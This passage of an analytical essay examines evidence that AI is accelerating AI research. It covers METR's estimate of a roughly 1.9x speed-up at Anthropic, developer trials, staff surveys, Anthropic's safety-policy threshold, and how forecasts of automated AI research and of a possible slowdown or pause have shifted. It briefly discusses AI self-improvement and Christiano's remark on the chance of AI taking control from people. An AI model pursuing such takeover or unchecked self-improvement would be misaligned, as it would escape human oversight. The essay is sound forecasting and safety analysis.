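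The arrangement also put some strain on METR's independence. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR points out that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions, but it criticised them anyway, which is somewhat reassuring.

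### Why the newest models matter so much

The 1.9x figure depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express reports that three of them are codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and finished training in July, August–September and September–October respectively. Without the newest models the estimate had been 1.7x, and in late September the Claude Opus 5.5 system card had put it at 1.5x or more, according to Zvi.

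A few models at the end of a series can change the slope a lot. Suppose scores used to rise 14 points a year and now rise 26.6, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the newest model had scored three points lower, the rise would be 23.6 points and the estimate would drop to 1.7. A fit through all the models is less sensitive than this comparison of end points, but the most recent models still affect it more than those in the middle.

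The estimates rose as newer models came in, so progress may still be accelerating. Alternatively, the latest models may be above the trend by chance, or Anthropic's benchmarks may no longer be hard enough to rank them well. Bot Mutiny notes METR's warning that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Results from two or three more models would help show which explanation is right.

Leaving out the unreleased models doesn't solve the problem, because the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos. With an old rate of 14 points a year, a one-time jump of 13 points brings a distant milestone forward by about 11 months, whereas a lasting pace of 1.9x roughly halves the wait, however long it is.

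### Why the baseline matters just as much

A speed-up of 1.9x could mean that recent progress was fast or that earlier progress was slow. METR's baseline covers the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's methods changed during that time. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering.

Epoch AI found that across the industry, capabilities grew roughly two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among others, after a one-off jump when they appeared. Suppose that Anthropic's progress sped up by 2.5x in February 2025 and never changed again. Its average pace over the baseline would be

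(11 × 1 + 8 × 2.5) / 19 = 1.6 times the oldest rate,

and its pace after October 2025 would be 2.5 times that rate. A comparison of the two periods would then show an acceleration of about 1.5x, although nothing had happened in October 2025. The one-off jump works in the opposite direction, since it falls inside the baseline and makes earlier growth look faster. The example doesn't show that this is what happened at Anthropic, but it makes a figure of 1.5x or less hard to interpret as the effect of agents. METR also names an unusually slow early growth rate among the reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration.

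When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4x. If recent growth was the same in both analyses, the baseline must have been about 36% faster for the industry than for Anthropic alone. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the 1.9x speed-up comes from errors in the old scores. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case those companies' scores are a poor guide to how fast their models' real abilities grew, and Anthropic's scores are a better one.

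Revenue offers a check that doesn't depend on benchmarks, but its faster growth is not yet good evidence of an acceleration. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, early 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total growth speeds up even if neither company grows any faster than before. The total would be good evidence of an acceleration only if its growth rate kept rising once Anthropic made up most of it.

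All of these results concern tasks with clear instructions. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer or language model can grade, and might not extend to "messy" ones. Choosing a research direction is a messy task, so a doubled pace on the AECI doesn't mean that agents are approaching self-direction twice as fast. METR also saw some evidence that growth in the index had at times understated growth in the models' real-world effect.

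### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. This part of the assessment matters most for the feedback models but has the weakest support. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, but others remain, such as a larger staff, more compute for experiments, better data or one unusually good idea. The evidence for AI's role came largely from interviews and surveys, which suggested that AI had doubled the pace at which capabilities improve.

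The 80% refers to the acceleration in October 2026, not to the whole preceding year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic, too, attributed the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research.

This timing raises a difficulty if the total pace was a steady 1.9x throughout the year. The contribution from other causes would have had to fall by almost three-quarters within about five months, just as AI's contribution rose to replace it. In one of their calculations, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026, which leaves 0.7 of the extra 0.9 to other causes. By October, with 80% of the extra 0.9 coming from AI, other causes added only about 0.2.

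A one-off human discovery could produce that pattern, since it raises the growth rate only while the company is putting it into use. The pattern could also arise if the total pace rose during the year and was above the 1.9x average by October. If neither happened, 80% is too high.

People still directed the research, and Anthropic's researchers used their models mainly as assistants. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A company may therefore be able to nearly double its pace of progress without AI directing any of the research, so forecasters can't infer from a 2x pace that AI has begun to do so.

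### What individual workers gain

METR's assessment compares one period with another, so anything else that changed between them can distort the result. A randomised trial avoids this, and METR ran one with early-2025 tools. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR then randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. Most chose Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

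Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to speed them up by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had sped them up by 20%.

The slowdown is weak evidence about late 2026, because the tools have improved so much and the developers knew their code unusually well. Developers' tendency to overestimate how much AI speeds them up may last longer. Because they took 19% longer with AI, they finished 0.84 times as much work per hour as they would have without it. They thought they were finishing about 1.2 times as much, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.4.

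METR tried to update the result in February 2026 and ran into a selection problem. Developers had come to rely on AI, and some declined to take part or held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her 25% of her time. If she withholds the five that AI helps with, because the trial might make her do them without it, the trial will find no saving. METR's data suggested that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but a trial with this flaw tends to underestimate the help, and by more as AI becomes more useful.

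#### Staff estimates

The 12x gain that employees reported for Anthropic's best internal model in October was twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If they overestimated as much as the developers in the trial, the true figure would be about 8x. The error could be much larger, since the figures come from informal Slack polls. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

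It is also hard for researchers to say how much AI speeds up their work. A researcher might use AI to make twelve charts when she would otherwise have made only the most useful one. She has produced twelve times as many charts but less than twelve times the value, because the other eleven were not worth making without AI. Her estimate of the speedup depends on which of the two she measures.

METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such evidence in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The later assessment suggests that this criticism was right.

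#### Merged code

Company records avoid the problem of self-reports but need interpretation. Anthropic says that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. It adds that it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to pad their code.

Kwa (2026) argued in July that the figure is still informative. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before 2025, and made standard economic assumptions about how people divide their time. In every model he tried, coding agents alone then gave a researcher an uplift of more than 2x. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

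The simple formula from the start of this section shows what the disagreement could be about:

| Share of the job that is coding | Uplift if all the code is as useful as before | Uplift if half of it is |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| One third | 2.0x | 1.6x |
| One half | 2.8x | 2.0x |

Kwa's result holds only if coding is a large part of research or code substitutes well for other work. The discussion of Kwa's post covered the opposite case, in which every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, then eliminating that time would let her do only twice as much research, and she would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would be impossible unless much of it was unnecessary. Researchers evidently use code differently now that it is easy to produce, for example by building tools they would once have managed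 without. How much those tools are worth remains unknown, and it can't be measured by counting lines of code.

#### The share of work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which sorts the company's research work by how much of it Claude does. In its post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

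An index of this kind measures the share of work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would speed up by at most 1/0.74, or 1.35x.

The share can also rise without people doing any less. If a team keeps doing its usual 100 tasks and Claude leads 35 new ones that weren't worth doing before, Claude's share is 26% (35 of 135). Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so rating errors could affect the trend as well as the level. The index comes closer than the other measures to showing who directs the research, and it would be even more useful if Anthropic separately reported how often Claude chose what to work on.

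### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The size of the speed-up has practical consequences under Anthropic's safety policy. METR reviewed the part of the company's August 2026 risk report about automated research, using both the public version and a private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

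The public and private versions of Anthropic's report differed in emphasis. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the company's overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The Associated Press story *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

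None of the available methods is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later, more thorough estimate had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data can't show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold in July. Whether it has crossed the threshold since then depends largely on how the threshold is worded.

If the rule counts only AI's contribution, the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues derive is below the threshold of two. If it counts the total pace, METR's central judgement of about 2x is at the threshold. The baseline also matters, because the 2025 text of Anthropic's policy compared progress with the 2018–2024 average, while METR compared it with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already faster in the later period, the policy's threshold is easier to reach than a doubling of METR's baseline.

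Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, reads the assessment and the policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he said only that AI was speeding up research by an amount that is hard to state exactly. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing and where it stands against its policy.

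### From a measured pace to "5 months ahead"

Lifland and colleagues turned METR's findings into two numbers that spread quickly: an AI-driven pace of 1.7x, and a lead of five months over the *AI 2027* scenario. The simplest way to reach 1.7 is to take the part of the pace above 1 and multiply it by AI's share:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Starting from METR's rounder judgement of 2x would give 1.8. Another definition gives a slightly lower number. If AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, the company without AI would be moving at 1.18 times the old pace, so AI makes it 1.9/1.18 = 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be now. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in what goes into the formula:

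| Measured pace | AI causes half of the increase | AI causes 80% | AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x (lowest of METR's alternative analyses) | 1.05x | 1.08x | 1.10x |
| 1.4x (all developers) | 1.20x | 1.32x | 1.40x |
| 1.9x (main estimate) | 1.45x | 1.72x | 1.90x |
| 2.9x (highest of METR's alternative analyses) | 1.95x | 2.52x | 2.90x |

Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed forecaster, had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Most of the table is still notable by that standard, since even the all-developer figure with an 80% share is slightly above his prediction. The case for a large AI effect is weaker than the case for some effect, because it requires both a high measured pace and a high share for AI.

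The formula also combines the 1.9x average since October 2025 with the 80% figure for October 2026. If the pace rose during the year, 1.72 is too low for the present. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently increased further.

For the second number, Lifland and colleagues compared 1.7x with the speed-up in the *AI 2027* scenario. A five-month lead in November 2026 means that the scenario reaches the same AI-driven pace around April 2027. The possible error in that lead depends on how steeply the scenario's speed-up rises. If AI's extra contribution in the scenario doubles every five months around that time, and 80% of the measured increase in pace is due to AI, a measured pace of 1.4x would erase the lead. METR wouldn't be surprised by a pace anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. Under the same assumptions, 1.3x would put reality about three months behind the scenario, and 3x would put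 it about eleven months ahead.

The scenario follows a fictional company that leads the field, while METR examined one real company, Anthropic, at its invitation. McCandlish says Anthropic began the process because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic may therefore be the developer where AI helps most, which would make it comparable to the scenario's company but unrepresentative of the industry.

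A company can be ahead of the scenario in research speed without being ahead in capability. In the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, so the company's speed in April comes from AI that programs better than any person. By Lifland and colleagues' estimate of 1.7x, Anthropic reached a similar speed with models that its researchers use mainly as assistants. Either assistants speed up research more than the scenario assumed, or the estimate is too high. If assistants are that effective, Anthropic is further from a superhuman researcher than the scenario's company was at the same speed, so the five-month lead can't simply be subtracted from the scenario's date for reaching one.

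## Using expert judgement and checking past forecasts

Every forecasting model needs some numbers that nobody has measured, such as the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so forecasters estimate them using judgement. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that data support only some of its model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

Forecasters also use judgement to allow for mistakes they haven't found. In April 2025 Eli Lifland's model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had left things out. In December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November 2026 he expected a system even more capable than a superhuman coder in 2027, which makes the model's date look closer. A single adjustment can't establish whether his judgement is better than his model.

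### How to read an expert's date

An expert's predicted date means little without the exact question, any condition attached to it, who answered and when. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, according to Sarma and colleagues. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year. Answers also varied greatly depending on whether researchers named a year for a given probability or a probability for a given year. None of the researchers had yet seen a reasoning model, so the survey is poor evidence of what AI researchers think now.

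People at AI companies tend to give earlier dates. They see unreleased systems, but their employers also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. The AI Futures Project gives their views a little weight. If nobody inside the companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would arrive by then. Some do expect it, so their view is weak evidence in favour.

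### What would change forecasters' minds

In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. It surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records on general forecasting questions. Both groups estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean progress at least three times as fast.

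The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought better post-training was the most likely source of rapid acceleration, and both thought a large speed-up in the growth of physical compute was unlikely.

The participants then answered again, this time assuming that AI had reached various milestones. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median forecast would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%, narrowing the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. But both groups said that AI beating people on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would barely change their forecasts, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

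Expected news has so little effect because the forecast already accounts for it. If a forecaster gives acceleration a 20% chance and is 90% sure that AI will beat people on RE-Bench, learning that it has done so can raise the chance of acceleration to at most 22% (0.2/0.9). A superforecaster who would go from 8% to 18% after seeing AI succeed at month-long projects must have given that success at most a 44% chance (0.08/0.18). Some participants also doubted that RE-Bench captures the novelty and open-ended planning that research requires.

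The study is only suggestive because it was small, METR doesn't consider its experts representative of the field, and participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. Events have also happened in a different order than the study assumed. In mid-2026 agents were still failing at open-ended projects much shorter than a month, but a few months later METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Acceleration may therefore begin before AI masters the projects that the superforecasters were waiting for.

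The question will resolve soon, because the two-year period must end before 2029 and so must start by the beginning of 2027. In the latest possible period, 2027 and 2028, progress would have to average three times the old pace. A pace that started at twice the old one and rose steadily to four times would be just enough. METR's doubling can't simply serve as the starting value, though, because it covers one company and uses a later baseline.

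### Dates given in 2026

After METR's assessment of Anthropic, several people published forecast dates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave his in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed his with Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Patel gave his own date in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The table adds the main earlier forecasts.

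| Forecaster | Date of statement | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Automated AI research** | | | | |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Kokotajlo, interviewed by Patel | 27 November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | His group assumes no slowdown |
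| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; he would be surprised to see nothing close by the end of 2028 | Nobody acts to slow progress (for 2028) |
| Clark | 4 May 2026 | AI that could plausibly build its own successor | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, in METR | August 2025 | Threefold acceleration of progress | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) before 2029 | None in these figures |
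| **General AI** | | | | |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Christiano, interviewed by Patel | 16 November 2026 | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year | Developers do not slow down |
| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | 27 November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert, through an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
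| Erdil, interviewed by Patel | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Patel | 24 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | None stated |

Medians can exaggerate disagreement. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but on the question they both answered, Erdil gave a probability of about 20% and Kokotajlo just over 50%. If someone thinks AI will either advance explosively within three years or take decades, their median depends on which path they give more than half of the probability. If Erdil raised the explosive path from 20% to 55%, his median would become more than a decade earlier.

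Christiano bases his early date partly on mathematics. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but pointed out it also attracts more investment. The comparison is most convincing for work that can be checked quickly, such as making code faster. A computer can check a formal proof in far less time than it takes to find out whether a training method works in a large model.

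In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano said that no quantitative model or class of similar past events yields a probability that AI will take control from people, so any figure is someone's subjective opinion. The same caution applies to his estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence.

#### Why others expect it later

Erdil doubts that better software alone can keep progress accelerating through many tenfold improvements. He thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this over the next three years. His argument is mainly about what happens after AI automates research, so one could accept it and still expect automated research soon.

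Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings at Anthropic, but he later grew less comfortable with that position. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two reasons. First, faster AI research doesn't show that a superhuman researcher would quickly become superhuman at everything else, since it might have to wait for data from other fields. Second, extra compute for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. If Tadepalli is right about experiments, continued acceleration depends on both how quickly Anthropic can add chips and how good its agents become.

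Naam calculates that the *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real-world task lengths more than a hundredfold. If task lengths doubled every four months, even that gap would close in 27 months, so his case for later dates depends mostly on his claim that the gap is widening. He also thinks much of Anthropic's speed-up came from catching up with its rivals. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, which fits this explanation.

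The forecasters who expect early dates are also less independent than they may appear. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world, in which Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, and calls METR's report the most influential new evidence. If five forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their dates is only as informative as asking 1.2 independent forecasters. The sceptics' arguments overlap too, since Naam and Tadepalli both think people read too much into the same assessment.

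### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often and explained each change, so its record is the best available for studying how forecasts change. The milestones in the table differ because the group didn't always report the same one.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | Starting point |
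| December 2025 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2032 (Automated Coder) | Changes to the model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2030 (Automated Coder) | New data, plus a lower target for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | About 2030 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | New methods, little net change |
| November 2026 | 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | 2027 (Superhuman AI Researcher) | New data, mainly METR's report |

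The title of *AI 2027* has misled people about the forecast behind it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario, and that other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed. A note added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the group's most likely single year, which can come well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates.

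In December 2025 the group's updated model put full coding automation three to five years later than before, mainly because it used a lower estimate of early speed-ups. The group said its changes to the model had shifted its views more than new evidence had. A simulation that draws random inputs for one model can't reveal errors in the model itself, so its range of dates will be too narrow by an unknown amount.

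The April 2026 update moved the forecasts in the opposite direction, mostly because METR's new task suite and the results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 pointed to a shorter doubling time. Kokotajlo's date moved by a year and a half, and only about six months of that came from his lower target horizon. Lifland's date moved at least as far without that change, so the shorter doubling time and the new measurements were enough to produce a large revision.

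In August the group switched to coding uplift as the main basis for its forecasts, and its dates hardly changed. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), new results on research taste led Lifland to assume that AI's taste would improve slightly faster. Brendan Halstead, whose forecasts appeared for the first time, thought his model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

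Lifland's largest revision, of about three years, came in November in response to new evidence from METR. The group filtered its existing simulations, which changed its estimates of the model's inputs but not the model's structure.

#### What the moves say about confidence

A forecaster can reasonably revise a predicted date earlier at one time and later at another. Someone who expects next month's evidence to favour an earlier date should already have moved their forecast earlier, so a careful forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict. Repeated revisions in the same direction would be more worrying.

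The size of a forecaster's revisions is a better test of confidence. In December 2025, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085, with a median of mid-2032. Eleven months later, he thought a harder milestone would probably arrive during 2027. If a forecaster is well calibrated, 10% of the events they give a 10% chance will happen, as will half of the events they give a 50% chance. Forecasts that start at 10% should therefore rise to 50% at most about one time in five. The dates and milestones don't match exactly, so this is only a rough limit on how often a revision as large as Lifland's should occur.

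The revision alone doesn't show that Lifland was overconfident, because the December distribution was very wide and left room for large changes. The speed-up at Anthropic is more serious, because its probability in the August model, three months earlier, was below 4%. Together with the three to five years that the model rewrite added, it suggests that readers should treat the group's current dates as less certain than they sound.

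### Scoring forecasts before the event

Nobody can yet score a forecast of automated AI research against the outcome, and Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a central weakness of the field. But a detailed forecast also includes predictions about the years before the event. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each prediction for 2025 with what happened and calculated a pace. For example, if a benchmark score rose by 13 points instead of the 20 predicted in the scenario, the pace was 65%.

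Their quantitative measures averaged about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on time. Preliminary analysis in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. Their dates imply that the scenario reaches an Automated Coder about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing 20 months by the pace gives a new date:

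- 60% of the predicted pace gives early 2028.
- 65% gives late 2027.
- 75% gives mid-2027.
- 90% gives early 2027.

The grade depends on how the forecaster combines the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecast date shifts by about 11 months between the lowest and highest of these grades. In August the group also dropped some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. Dropping predictions can change the grade even when nothing new has happened.

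Some predictions matter more than others for forecasting when AI could improve itself. Uplift, or AI's effect on the pace of progress, was much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how large uplift was when the scenario began. In November the same group judged uplift to be five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who relied on the average of all the measures would have missed that uplift had changed the most.

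*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside check, found that essentially everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. The early predictions were about a month late, since five months of predicted progress had taken six, a pace of 83%. At that pace, the Automated Coder would arrive four months late. The check also describes these predictions as the easiest to verify, so they were a weak test of the later ones.

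#### Separating a model from its inputs

Older forecasts show why it helps to grade each part separately. In 2020 Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and her median for AGI was 2050. A retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that she and Tom Davidson, who built on her method, were close on spending and the price of computing but had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, improvement of 200% a year compounds to a 243-fold gain, compared with 3.7-fold at 30%.

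Davidson's model originally gave a date of 2040, but with updated figures for compute and algorithms it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. If the new dates are closer to the truth, most of the original error came from the model's inputs rather than its structure. A forecaster can test any model by giving it only the data available at an earlier time and comparing its predictions with what happened next.

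Short-range forecasts of the time horizon give quicker feedback. In January, Cotra guessed that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and in May, Clark reported that Cotra no longer thought 100 hours unreasonable. But both figures are beyond the range that METR's standard suite can measure reliably, so METR can't cleanly score either forecast. Forecasters who want feedback have to choose a quantity that can still be measured when the date arrives.

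Noise in the measurement also weakens a test. Suppose one forecaster gave a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7x by November, and another gave 30%. If the speed-up certainly happened, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 7.5 to 1. But if METR's estimate is only 1.5 times as likely when the speed-up is real as when it isn't, the ratio falls to 1.13 to 1. The August model's failure should therefore count against it more or less heavily depending on how much one trusts METR's estimate.

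### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its forecast dates accounted for a possible deliberate slowdown in AI development. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed that they did not. Since then, the project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Comparisons with earlier updates may therefore mix forecasts that account for a slowdown with forecasts that do not.

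To get the chance that an event will actually happen, one has to add the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening in time. The overall chance is

0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 44%.

An event that is more likely than not under the condition becomes less likely than not in practice.

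Governments or companies are more likely to slow AI development if progress is alarmingly fast, which makes it hard to score forecasts that assume no slowdown. Imagine 100 possible futures, in 50 of which AI would automate research in 2027 if nobody intervened. Governments or companies intervene in 20 of those 50 and in 5 of the other 50. That leaves 75 futures without a slowdown, and AI automates research in 30 of them, or 40%. Someone who checked only those 75 would conclude that a 50% forecast had been too high, although it was exactly right about what was technically feasible.

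How much a pause or slowdown delays the date depends on what the companies stop doing. A short pause like those at AI companies in 2026 delays a company's own work by at most the length of the pause, and by less if its researchers keep preparing the next experiments. It may not delay the event at all if another company reaches it first. A lasting reduction in pace has a much larger effect. If 12 months of progress remain at the current pace and the pace halves after three months, the event arrives in 21 months instead of 12.

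Christiano argues that the companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. This would slow growth in effective compute without stopping it. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues use, hardware and investment alone would still multiply effective compute by 3.75 each year, compared with 11.25 when algorithms also improve. On a logarithmic scale, that is 55% of the usual progress. A year-long pause in algorithmic progress would delay a capability milestone by only about five months if companies kept adding chips and used them for training.

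An agreed slowdown would also need a measure of progress that companies could report and others could check. The newsletter *AI #197* describes OpenAI's proposal from late 2026 to use the perplexity of its base models, a measure of how poorly they predict text before post-training. Publishing it regularly would give forecasters a new series to test their forecasting models against. But as METR noted in its 2025 study, perplexity doesn't capture improvements in post-training, where the study's participants thought rapid acceleration was most likely. So a company could keep to an agreed limit on perplexity while its agents became much better at research.
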